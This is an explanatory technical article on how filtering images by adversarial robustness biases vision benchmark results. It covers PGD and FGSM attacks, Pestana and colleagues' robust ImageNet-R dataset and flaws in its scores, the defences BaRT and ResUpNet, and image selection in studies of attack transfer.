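# Robust and Non-Robust Image Subsets in Vision Benchmarks, and the Bias They Can Introduce

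## What a robustness score measures and what filtering changes

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "red fox" or "banana". To build one, researchers show a neural network many labelled pictures and adjust it until its answers match the labels, then test it on pictures it has not seen. The standard source of pictures for both training and testing is ImageNet, a collection of photographs arranged by the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that made it standard. The organisers chose 1,000 categories, gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, paid crowdworkers to check them, and gave each photograph a single correct label.

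ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026). The test labels are not public, so researchers commonly test on the validation images, and a published "ImageNet accuracy" is usually a score on those. Some of the validation labels are wrong. Annotators who relabelled 625 of the classes for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that about 5% of the images had no correct label on the list. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which relabels the whole validation set, shows that such errors carry over into test sets that other groups have derived from ImageNet.

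Many studies of how easily classifiers fail use only some of a benchmark's images, such as those that survive an attack, fool a model, or make two models disagree. These images form a filtered subset, which is a set of images kept because of how one or more models or annotators responded to them. A finding on a filtered subset may not hold for the images it was drawn from, depending on what a robustness score measures.

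### Attacks within a budget

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) calculate it by giving each image a one if the model labels it correctly and a zero otherwise, then averaging the scores.

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model misclassify it. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value on a 0-to-255 scale change by up to 8. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels. Robust accuracy is the share of images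 a model still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget.

The simplest attack takes one step. During training, a network computes a loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives the direction in which to move each pixel value to make the answer worse still. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed moving every pixel value by the full budget in its harmful direction. This is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

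$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

with $x$ the image, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the loss and $\theta$ the network's parameters. Their explanation of why so small a change does so much harm starts from a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$, the attack shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs although no single input moves by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so with ε at 0.007 and an invented average weight of 0.01 the sum moves by about 10.5 (arithmetic). Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out.

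Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The attacker takes a small step of size α, recomputes the gradient, and steps again. Whenever a step leaves the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes, the projection Π brings the image back to the nearest permitted point. Because the outcome could depend on the starting point, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is good evidence but not proof, so every robust accuracy remains an upper bound, because another attack may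 succeed on an image where the first one failed.

An adversarial image made with one model can also fool another, which is called transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues tested two networks on handwritten digits, using FGSM with an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images made against it. The second, which they had trained on such images (a method now called adversarial training), misclassified 17.9% of the images made against itself and 19.6% of those made against the first. Since the transferred images fooled the second network slightly more often, the single-step attack made directly against it must have failed on some images that could have been altered to fool it within the same ε.

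### The score is an average

Mądry and colleagues define what a robust model should minimise as

$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack on one image, and the $\mathbb{E}$ in front is an average over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ from which the images come. Robust accuracy is also an average over images, but each image contributes a one or a zero instead of a loss. Changing the images can therefore change the score even when the model, attack and budget stay the same.

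Results from *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) show by how much. The study attacked an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, with 100 steps of PGD at three budgets. Suppose a researcher keeps only the 61.6% of images that this network still classifies correctly under attack at a budget of 8/255, then repeats the whole evaluation separately on the kept images and on the rest.

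| Budget | All images (Crawford and colleagues) | The 616 kept (arithmetic) | The 384 left out (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 87.8% | 100% | 68% |
| 3/255 | 83.2% | 100% | 56% |
| 8/255 | 61.6% | 100% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 14.2% | 23% | 0% |

The last two columns are based on the assumption that an image robust at a large budget is also robust at every smaller one. This is true for a perfect attack, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, and nearly true for a good attack. At 3/255, the same network makes no errors on one set of images and misclassifies almost half of the other.

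Attack success rate, a common robustness measure, has a built-in filter. In the definition Zimmerli and colleagues use, it counts only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack, and reports the share of those that the model gets wrong afterwards. Two models with different clean accuracy are therefore scored on different sets of images. The filter is sensible, since an attack cannot cause an error that the model already makes, but it hides the errors that an attack corrects. Such corrections can happen because models often get an image wrong only narrowly. For attacks where the unaltered originals were missing, Zimmerli and colleagues estimated the rate from the fall in overall accuracy. When they checked this estimate on 36 models and 19 attacks, it was 3.09 percentage points too low on average, because models correctly classified some images after the attack that they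 had first got wrong.

### Three kinds of filter

Researchers can keep the images that models still classify correctly under attack, as in the table above. These images are called robust, but the label is meaningful only if the models, attack and attack budget are named. Researchers can also keep the images that fool a model, usually without any attack. ImageNet-A, the best-known example, consists of natural photographs that a classifier got wrong. A third option is to sort the images by agreement between models and discard none. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a standard and an adversarially trained network on the 50,000 unaltered validation images. Both networks were right on 33,071 images and both were wrong on 9,787. Only the standard network was right on 5,002, and only the adversarially trained network was right on 2,140.

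Suppose a laboratory runs network A on 1,000 photographs and keeps the 200 that A gets wrong. A is the selecting model, the one whose predictions decide which images stay. Network B, which played no part in the choice, is a held-out model. The retention rate, the share of candidates that the filter keeps, is 20%. A scores zero on the 200 photographs however good it is, because the filter kept only its errors. B's score on them is a real measurement, although B may share some of A's weaknesses. That score describes only the 200 photographs, not the original 1,000.

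Suppose the laboratory now trims the edges of the 200 photographs and tests A again. Some of A's errors were near misses, so A might get 50 right this time. Its score would rise from zero to 25% even though the network hasn't changed. This is an example of regression to the mean. Images chosen for an extreme noisy score tend to score less extremely when measured again.

The same thing happens in real data. Zhang and colleagues cropped 2% from the edges of the validation images and repeated their sorting. Of the 2,140 images that only the adversarially trained network had classified correctly, 738 left the group, while 873 other images entered it. So 66% of the original members stayed and 1.8% of all other images joined, while the group's share of all images barely changed, from 4.3% to 4.6% (percentages calculated from the counts). Zhang and colleagues call this a "Substitution Paradox" and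 interpret it as a lasting property of models and data that a small change only redistributes. They may be right about the mechanism, which they also tested in separate experiments. But the turnover alone is weak evidence for it, because any borderline classification measured twice would show the same pattern. Images like these, whose predicted class changes under small or non-adversarial changes, are fragile images.

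Selecting images that a model gets wrong also selects mislabelled images, because a good model's answer will usually differ from a wrong label. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that models fail on, and about half of it comes from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) matched the images it could from that half to an earlier relabelling of the ImageNet validation set. Raters had accepted none of the classes shown to them for 39% of the matched images, compared with 6% of the whole validation set.

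### Robust images and robust features

The phrase "non-robust" has an older and different use in this field, and the two are easy to confuse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, applied it to features. A feature in their sense is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, for instance a measure of how furry the picture looks. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows:

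$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Both conditions are averages over a whole distribution, so they describe a pattern in the data, whereas an image's robustness is a yes-or-no fact about that image and particular models. A robust image can still contain many non-robust features, because it counts as robust if the attack fails to change the models' predictions.

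The methods also differ, because the filters described above select existing images without changing them, whereas Ilyas and colleagues modified the images. In one experiment they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network classified it as a different class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled throughout. A new network trained on it still reached 63.3% accuracy on the original test set when the new classes were random, and 43.7% when all images from a class were given the same wrong class, compared with 10% for guessing. In another experiment, for each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network's internal response to it matched the response to the training image. Ordinary training on these modified images produced a network with some resistance to attack.

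Crawford and colleagues (2026) retain the central finding but draw narrower conclusions from it. They repeated the second experiment and got 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original pictures. At 8/255, robust accuracy fell to 2.0%, while adversarial training gave 61.6%. They conclude that the supposedly robust pictures still contain non-robust features.

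Crawford and colleagues also argue that some adversarial examples use no feature of the data at all. To find them, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and checked whether the altered image also changed the copies' answers. If the answers hardly changed, they called the image an adversarial bug, meaning a flaw specific to the attacked network. On a standard network, 39.6% of the successful attacks at 3/255 moved the copies less than a tenth as far as a real change of class would, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. The test relies on the copies having learned much the same features, and they acknowledge that there is no sharp line between bugs and features. Still, an image that fails a small-budget attack may have failed because of one training run, and retraining the same network could put it in the other subset.

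Non-robust features also occur outside everyday photographs. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the relabelling experiment on five medical datasets, but first filtered out the images that their first network misclassified. On tissue slides, networks trained on non-robust features alone reached 59.24% balanced accuracy (the average over classes), where guessing gives 11%. On the same slides, a standard network scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. When the team blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the test images, the standard network fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one to 45.78%. The degradations were artificial and the images only 32 pixels wide, so it is unclear how large that reversal would be in a clinic. Zhang and colleagues argue that non-robust features sometimes mislead a standard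 network even on unaltered images. Their study uses both vocabularies, because they sort whole images into groups and then explain the groups by features.

### Two datasets called ImageNet-R

Two datasets are called ImageNet-R. One holds artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and researchers use it to test whether a classifier handles a change of style. Zimmerli and colleagues mean this one when they list ImageNet-R among their attacks. The other holds photographs that resisted adversarial attack, and is the first kind of filtered subset described above. Scores on the two are not interchangeable. Ilyas and colleagues also head a column of results "ImageNet" with a subscript R, apparently for Restricted ImageNet, a version with fewer and broader classes.

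## Keeping images that survive an attack

A defence is anything added to a classifier to help it resist attacks. Researchers who test one often use a sample of ImageNet instead of all 50,000 validation images. Many also leave out images that the classifier already gets wrong. Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space* that the choice of sample can change the results considerably.

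They drew five random, non-overlapping subsets of 5,000 validation images each and attacked three standard networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121). The results were almost the same across the five subsets. For example, ResNet-50's accuracy was between 74.8% and 77.0% on clean images, and between 6.7% and 8.0% after FGSM with an ε of 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale. Two other subsets, which they named "Best" and "Worst", gave different results. Under the same attack, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 18.4% on Best and from 73.7% to 4.8% on Worst. Best contains more images that the network classifies correctly, but that explains only part of the difference. Of the images that ResNet-50 classified correctly before the attack, about 19% survived FGSM on Best, compared with 10% on the first random subset and 7% on Worst (calculated from the accuracies). The advantage disappeared under PGD,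 where ResNet-50's accuracy on Best was only 0.1% at the same ε.

The team judged that Best would misrepresent ImageNet and tested their own defence on a random subset and on Worst. In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Pestana, Liu and colleagues then deliberately collected images that resist attacks. They believed that some published defences had reached nearly 100% accuracy because the researchers had hand-picked the test images. They presented their dataset as a counterpart to ImageNet-A.

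### From a million photographs to 15,554

Pestana and colleagues searched Flickr with keywords for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and downloaded 1,000 photographs per class. They used only photographs from the previous two years, so that few if any would already be in ImageNet. They then kept the photographs that DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 all labelled correctly, and called these "easy" images. Finally, they attacked every easy image with PGD, once against each network, and kept it if all three networks were still right. In symbols, a photograph $x$ with label $y$ stays if

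$$M_k(x)=y \quad\text{and}\quad M_k\big(A_\varepsilon(x, M_k)\big)=y \quad\text{for } k=1,2,3,$$

where $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ are the networks and $A_\varepsilon(x,M_k)$ is the photograph after an attack on network $M_k$ within the budget ε.

| Step | Images left | Retention rate at this step (arithmetic) | Share of the original million (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr search | about 1,000,000 | – | 100% |
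| Three networks agree on the correct label | 434,337 | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| All three still right after PGD at ε = 0.01 | 15,554 | 3.6% | 1.6% |

The 43.4% does not measure the networks' accuracy, because each photograph is labelled with the class whose keyword found it, and a keyword search also returns photographs of other things. Pestana and colleagues describe no human check of these labels. The agreement filter removes the mislabelled photographs, but also genuine pictures of the class that any of the three networks gets wrong. Wrong labels should therefore be rare in the final dataset, and so should unusual views of an object.

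The 3.6% survival rate is surprisingly high. A budget of 0.01 is small, equal to 2.55 on the 0-to-255 scale, but at most 0.1% of images in the random ImageNet subsets survived PGD at that budget against ResNet-50 alone. At that rate, fewer than 1,000 of the 434,337 easy Flickr images would have survived. The keyword search for recent photographs may have found plainer pictures of the object. The attack may also have been weaker this time, which is hard to check because Pestana and colleagues do not give the number of PGD steps.

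The surviving images are also very unevenly spread over the classes. No image survived in 396 of the 1,000 classes. The other 604 classes have 25.75 images on average, but their median is only 7. These figures imply that half of the 604 classes hold at most 2,114 images in total, and the remaining 302 hold at least 86% of the dataset. A random subset of ImageNet validation images has about five images per class. Comparing this subset with the surviving images is therefore partly a comparison between classes, and an object that is easy to recognise from any angle may raise the score regardless of the individual photograph.

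### Selecting and held-out networks

The table gives accuracy after PGD with no defence. Its random subsets are three of the five from the 2020 paper, whose results Pestana and colleagues reprinted, so they contain ImageNet images rather than Flickr photographs.

| Network | Selecting model? | Robust set, ε = 0.01 | Robust set, ε = 0.04 | Random subsets, ε = 0.01 | Random subsets, ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
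| DenseNet-121 | Yes | 100% | 22.1% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 99.8% | 17.5% | 0.0–0.1% | 0.0% |
| Inception-v3 | Unclear | 87.2% | 42.9% | – | – |
| MnasNet | No | 57.9% | 8.6% | – | – |
| MobileNet | No | 55.4% | 8.4% | – | – |
| VGG-16 | Apparently not | 54.3% | 11.2% | 0.0–0.7% | 0.2% |
| ShuffleNet | No | 41.3% | 5.8% | – | – |

DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 score close to 100% at 0.01 because the filter kept only images they had already classified correctly under that attack. Their scores still show that the filter is repeatable. When Pestana and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 again, it failed on only 0.2% of the images, so few had passed by luck.

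MnasNet, MobileNet and ShuffleNet were not used to select the images, yet they still classified 41% to 58% of the attacked images correctly. On a set of non-robust photographs from the same Flickr collection, all seven networks scored 0% at both budgets. An image that resists attacks on some networks is therefore much more likely to resist an attack on another. This resistance depends on the image, or at least on its class, and not only on the models used for selection.

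However, about half of the robustness is lost when the network changes. Noise in the attack cannot explain the loss, because repeating the attack on ResNet-50 gave almost the same result. The adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues found suggest that the loss occurs because a held-out network has its own flaws, which the filter never tested. The held-out networks here are also fairly similar to the selecting models, since all are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, so less robustness might remain on a network with a different design or different training data.

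The non-robust set may have only 64 images, although Pestana and colleagues state that each of their sets has 5,000. All seven clean accuracies on it are multiples of 1/64, such as 87.5% and 90.6%, which would be an odd coincidence with 5,000 images but is expected from a single batch of 64. The contrast with the robust set would still hold, because a score of zero out of 64 makes a true accuracy above about 5% unlikely. VGG-16 also scores 54.3% on the robust set and less than 1% on 15,000 random ImageNet images, a comparison that does not depend on the non-robust set.

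Pestana and colleagues are inconsistent about which networks selected the images. They name DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 when describing both the filter and how they tell robust images from non-robust ones. But their definition of an easy image uses DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and VGG-16 as an example, and their implementation details list VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 as the networks they attacked. The scores resolve most of this inconsistency, because a selecting model must score near 100% at 0.01, which almost certainly rules out VGG-16.

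It is safer to leave Inception-v3 out of both the selecting and the held-out groups. Its accuracy of 87.2% is too low for a selecting model under the same attack, but well above every held-out score. It also has by far the highest accuracy at 0.04. Inception-v3 normally takes larger images than the other networks, so the team may have prepared the images differently for the filter and for the test, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

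The results for repeated samples also have a flaw. Pestana and colleagues split the robust images at random into three groups of 5,000, called R1, R2 and R3, and tested three networks on each group in ten conditions. All 30 results for R2 are identical to those for R3, to one decimal place. This is probably a copying error, because two separate samples would almost never match so closely, and the groups with the same names differ slightly in another table. The R1 results differ from the duplicated results by at most one percentage point, which still suggests that results vary little between samples, though this comparison covers only two samples instead of three.

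### Why some images resist

Testing every image with attacks on several networks is slow, so Pestana and colleagues looked for a faster way to predict which images are robust. They trained several classifiers to distinguish the 15,554 robust images from an equal number of non-robust ones, a task where random guessing would be right half the time.

Some of these classifiers used only texture. For each image, the team computed grey-level co-occurrence matrices, tables in which the entry $P_{ij}$ records how often a pixel of brightness $i$ has a neighbour of brightness $j$ at a given distance and angle. They computed a table for each combination of four angles and three distances and summarised each table with six statistics, which gave 72 numbers per image. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 75.0% accuracy with these numbers. Image networks that the team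 fine-tuned for the same task reached about 88%.

The most useful texture statistic was dissimilarity,

$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,|i-j|,$$

which is large when neighbouring pixels differ a lot in brightness. Images with low dissimilarity were more likely to be robust. This suggests that smooth images with little fine detail resist attack better, perhaps because the networks rely on fine texture and an attack can imitate it with small changes. Pestana and colleagues did not test that mechanism, for instance by smoothing an image and attacking it again.

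The uneven spread over classes could explain at least part of the result more simply. A predictor could ignore texture and call an image robust whenever it belongs to one of the 302 classes with the most robust images. It would be right on at least 86% of the robust images. If the non-robust images were spread evenly over all 1,000 classes, it would also be right on 70% of those, which works out to an overall accuracy of about 78%. The non-robust images are probably not spread evenly, which would lower that figure. Still, knowing the class might be as useful as all 72 texture statistics, and a fine-tuned image network can recognise classes. A fairer test would compare robust and non-robust images of the same class.

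A model's confidence is a poor guide to which images are robust. Pestana and colleagues measured the gap between ResNet-50's highest and second-highest outputs, and many non-robust images had a wider gap than robust ones. The time people need to see an image to recognise it may be a better guide. *Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models* links this time to a model's vulnerability on the image. It also cites earlier measurements which found that people recognise most of ImageNet's test images quickly. If both findings hold, keeping only the images that survive an attack selects the easiest images from an already easy benchmark.

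Pestana and colleagues also claim that the texture classifiers lose less accuracy than the image networks when an attack alters the images before they are classified as robust or non-robust. The random forest's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.1%, while the fine-tuned DenseNet-121's fell from 88.0% to 67.3%. But they also report that 97.0% of the images this network classified as robust were robust, and that it found 75.7% of all the robust images. With equal numbers of robust and non-robust images, those two figures imply an accuracy of about 87%. At least one of the three numbers must be wrong, and if it is the 67.3%, the network's accuracy barely fell.

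### Scores for a whole dataset

Pestana and colleagues proposed three scores to measure how much a test set favours the defender. The Adversarial Robust Dataset score, ARD, is the share of images in a dataset $D$ whose predicted class does not change under attack:

$$\mathrm{ARD}=\frac{\big|\{x\in D: M(x)=M(A_\varepsilon(x,M))\}\big|}{|D|}.$$

ARD measures how often a model gives the same answer to an image before and after an attack. It doesn't depend on the correct label, so an image that the model gets wrong in the same way both times counts as robust, and ARD can be higher than robust accuracy. At an ε of 0.01, the three robust sets have an ARD of 1.00 for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 and 0.51 to 0.53 for VGG-16, while the non-robust sets score between 0.03 and 0.08.

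The Adversarial Minimum Perturbation (AMP) score is the smallest budget ε at which at least a chosen share $P$ of the images change class. The algorithm starts with ε at zero, attacks every image, and lists those that change class. If the list contains less than a share $P$ of the images, the algorithm raises ε by a fixed step and attacks them all again.

The algorithm as printed has an error: it never empties the list between rounds, so an image that fails at two budgets counts twice. Suppose 30% of images fail at one budget and 45% at the next. The list's length then reaches 75% of the dataset's size, so a 70% threshold would count as met, although only 45% of the images fail.

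The published values suggest that the actual code had the same error. For VGG-16 on R1, the published budget at which 90% of images fail is 0.01. But VGG-16's ARD on the same set is 0.51 at 0.01 and 0.11 at 0.04, so the correct budget must be above 0.04. The other AMP values are therefore unreliable too, especially at high thresholds.

The Adversarial Defense-friendly score, ADF, is meant to be the share of images that a defence recovers after an attack. Pestana and colleagues' printed algorithm for it contains no defence. It is the ARD algorithm with the list renamed. With $T$ for the defence, the definition requires

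$$\mathrm{ADF}=\frac{\big|\{x\in D: M(x)=M\big(T(A_\varepsilon(x,M))\big)\}\big|}{|D|}.$$

The team probably did apply the defences in practice, since the published ADF values differ from one defence to another.

Even the corrected formula does not measure recovery, because it also counts images on which the attack failed. With one of the defences, ResNet-50 has an ADF of 0.98 on R1 at 0.01, but the ARD of 1.00 shows there was nothing to recover. Pestana and colleagues note elsewhere that robust images and defence-friendly images do not overlap at the same budget. A score consistent with this distinction would count only the images on which the attack succeeded.

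### Images that a defence can rescue

Pestana and colleagues tested two defences, both of which alter an image before it reaches the classifier. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies several randomly chosen operations, such as blurring, added noise and JPEG compression, in random order and at random strength. ResUpNet, the team's own defence from 2020, separates an image into brightness and colour, cleans the brightness with a neural network, and recombines the two.

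The table gives accuracy after PGD for one selecting and one held-out model.

| Network and images | ε | No defence | BaRT | ResUpNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.01 | 99.8% | 93.9% | 86.0% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.04 | 17.5% | 34.9% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-50, non-robust | 0.01 | 0% | 5.9% | 28.0% |
| ResNet-50, non-robust | 0.04 | 0% | 2.0% | 6% |
| MobileNet, robust | 0.01 | 55.4% | 60.0% | 73.5% |
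| MobileNet, robust | 0.04 | 8.4% | 22.3% | 65.7% |
| MobileNet, non-robust | 0.01 | 0% | 4.4% | 15.6% |
| MobileNet, non-robust | 0.04 | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |

For ResNet-50 at 0.01, both defences lower accuracy on the robust images. The high accuracy there comes from the filter, and the defences only damage some of the images. The results at 0.04 are better evidence, because PGD fools MobileNet on 91.6% of the robust images at that budget. ResUpNet restores the correct answer on at least 63% of those, compared with none on the non-robust set (by arithmetic). The filter used neither a defence nor MobileNet, so it is a genuine finding that images that resist small changes are also easier to repair after larger ones.

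Using the Flickr photographs also avoids a weakness in the earlier tests of ResUpNet. Pestana and colleagues trained it on 40,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, then drew their test subsets from the same 50,000. Only 10,000 validation images were not used for training, so at least 15,000 of the 25,000 images in the five random subsets were also training images.

The attacks in these tests were probably not aimed at the defences. With ResUpNet in place, ResNet-50 correctly classified 83.9% of the clean robust images and 86.0% of the attacked ones. VGG-16's accuracy rose from 61.1% on clean images to 69.2% on attacked ones. An attack that took ResUpNet into account should not improve accuracy. The scores rose because ResUpNet learned mostly from attacked images and handles those better than clean ones. *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity*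 (2020) says that a new defence must be tested before publication against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence.

According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), BaRT's developers had tested it against such an attack. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws of the transformations. For operations that have no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression, it trains a small network to imitate each operation and uses that network's gradient instead.

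In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) showed that the imitations were poor. Each imitation network computed an output pixel only from input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so it could not reproduce a crop, which moves pixels much further. The original code was not available, so they rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, with an attack budget of 16/255. Accuracy was 88% on clean images. It fell to 52% under the original kind of attack, to 36% when the attacker treated every transformation as if it did nothing, and to 25% when the attacker used exact gradients wherever they existed.

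They then built the strongest random-transformation defence they could, using only operations with exact gradients. On Imagenette, its accuracy was 71% under the usual attack but 6% under a stronger one with a different loss and a better optimiser. On CIFAR-10, switching to the stronger attack lowered accuracy only from 34% to 30%.

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) is more favourable to BaRT, calling it one of the few defences to keep some robustness against attacks tailored to it and citing 29% on CIFAR-10. But the general advice has turned against random defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that randomness added without a principled reason rarely helps. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) adds that it can make matters worse, because an attacker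 who can try repeatedly needs only one lucky draw. It recommends also testing the defence with the randomness removed.

None of these later studies compared robust with non-robust images. The robust ones may well remain easier to defend, since the difference between the two sets is large and both faced the same attack. But the defended accuracies in the table are probably too high, and a stronger attack could bring accuracy on both sets close to zero.

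### Stronger attacks on the robust images

The images labeled "robust" withstand only attacks with a small perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.04, about 10 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, PGD fools the two models used to select the images on roughly four out of five robust images, and the held-out models on about nine out of ten.

A better attack might also succeed at ε = 0.01. This is worth checking because the Flickr photographs survived at an unexpectedly high rate, and because DDN, a third attack that Pestana and colleagues used, behaved oddly. DDN has no fixed ε, and searches over a set number of iterations for the smallest change that fools the model. On the robust images, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 scored exactly 100% whether DDN ran for 20, 40 or 60 iterations.

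Those scores are weak evidence of robustness, because PGD fools both networks with small changes to most of the same images. MobileNet also scored 73.4% on the non-robust set after 20, 40 and 60 iterations of DDN, although PGD had reduced its score to 0%. DDN had probably stalled, or the team had run it with unsuitable settings. Retesting all 15,554 images with a stronger attack would show how many are still robust at 0.01.

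A limited search found no studies up to 2026 that reused the dataset, though some may exist. They would be harder to find because the dataset shares the name ImageNet-R with the set of artistic renditions. The ImageNet-R entry in the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, describes the renditions.

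## Fragile starting images in studies of attack transfer

Pestana and colleagues attacked each network with its own gradients. An outside attacker often cannot compute these because the owner keeps the network's parameters private. The attacker can still build an adversarial image on another network, the source model, and try it on the private one, the target model. Studies of transfer measure how often such images fool the target model, and many of these studies start from images that have already passed a filter.

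### Why every model has to be right first

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) gives the usual reason for testing only on images that the models classify correctly. If two networks already misclassify the original image, their errors on the altered one reveal little about the attack. The study therefore used 100 random ImageNet validation images that all five of its networks classified correctly. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) and *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) applied the same rule to samples of 5,000 images. *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2020) required only the source models to classify its 1,000 images correctly, so a target model could be wrong before the attack began.

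A fair test of attack transfer between one source network and one target network requires only that those two classify the starting images correctly. Requiring every network in the study to do so gives all pairs the same images, which makes their transfer rates comparable. But every network then affects which images are selected, and the least accurate networks exclude the most.

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) applied the rule with seven networks. Five were convolutional networks: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The other two, ViT-B and ViT-L, were vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. All seven correctly classified 19,025 of the 50,000 validation images, so the rule kept 38% of them.

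Ozbulak and colleagues list each network's accuracy in their conference slides, and the image counts here are calculated from the reported percentages. AlexNet is right on 56% of the validation images, so its errors alone exclude about 22,000. The other six networks together exclude only about 9,000 more, bringing the total to 62% of the set. ViT-L is right on 82%, or about 41,000 images, but the filter discards more than half of those because at least one other network misclassifies them. Even if the two transformers never erred on the same image, both would be right on at least 31,000. A study of transfer between only these two could therefore use at least 12,000 images that the filter removes.

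Two studies that use different networks measure transfer on different kinds of image, even if both draw at random from ImageNet. The excluded images are probably easier to attack, since a network that classifies a difficult image correctly often does so by a small margin. Ozbulak and colleagues accept this and describe their study as a best-case analysis.

### Seven networks and 42 transfers

The team ran three attacks on all 19,025 images, using each of the seven networks in turn. The attacks were PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW), and MI-FGSM. CW searches for a small $\ell_2$ change that makes the network score a chosen wrong class above all others by a set margin. MI-FGSM resembles PGD but follows a running total of past gradients, so a single misleading gradient has less influence on the direction of a step.

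Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. If it failed, the team tried another class, up to five times. PGD and MI-FGSM ran for 50 steps with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale (38/255), fifteen times the budget at which attacks on the robust Flickr photographs had failed. After every step, the team checked whether the other six networks' predictions had changed, and it saved the smallest perturbation that worked. Checking every step gave each attack more chances to succeed than testing only its final image would have.

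For each image and attack, the transfer count $T$ is the number of ordered pairs of networks for which the attack transferred:

$$T(x)=\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf{1}\big[M_j(x_{i\to j})\neq y\big],$$

where $x_{i\to j}$ is the image altered with network $M_i$ and tested on network $M_j$. Seven sources with six targets each make 42 pairs, so $T$ runs from 0 to 42.

The experiment produced 825,005 successful transfers, of which 173,542 came from PGD, 115,688 from CW and 535,775 from MI-FGSM. Each attack had 799,050 possible transfers, so the success rates were 22% for PGD, 14% for CW and 67% for MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM accounts for about two thirds of the successes, so any statistic that pools the attacks mostly describes MI-FGSM. Averaged over the attacks, 585 images transferred fewer than 5 times and 1,743 more than 25 times.

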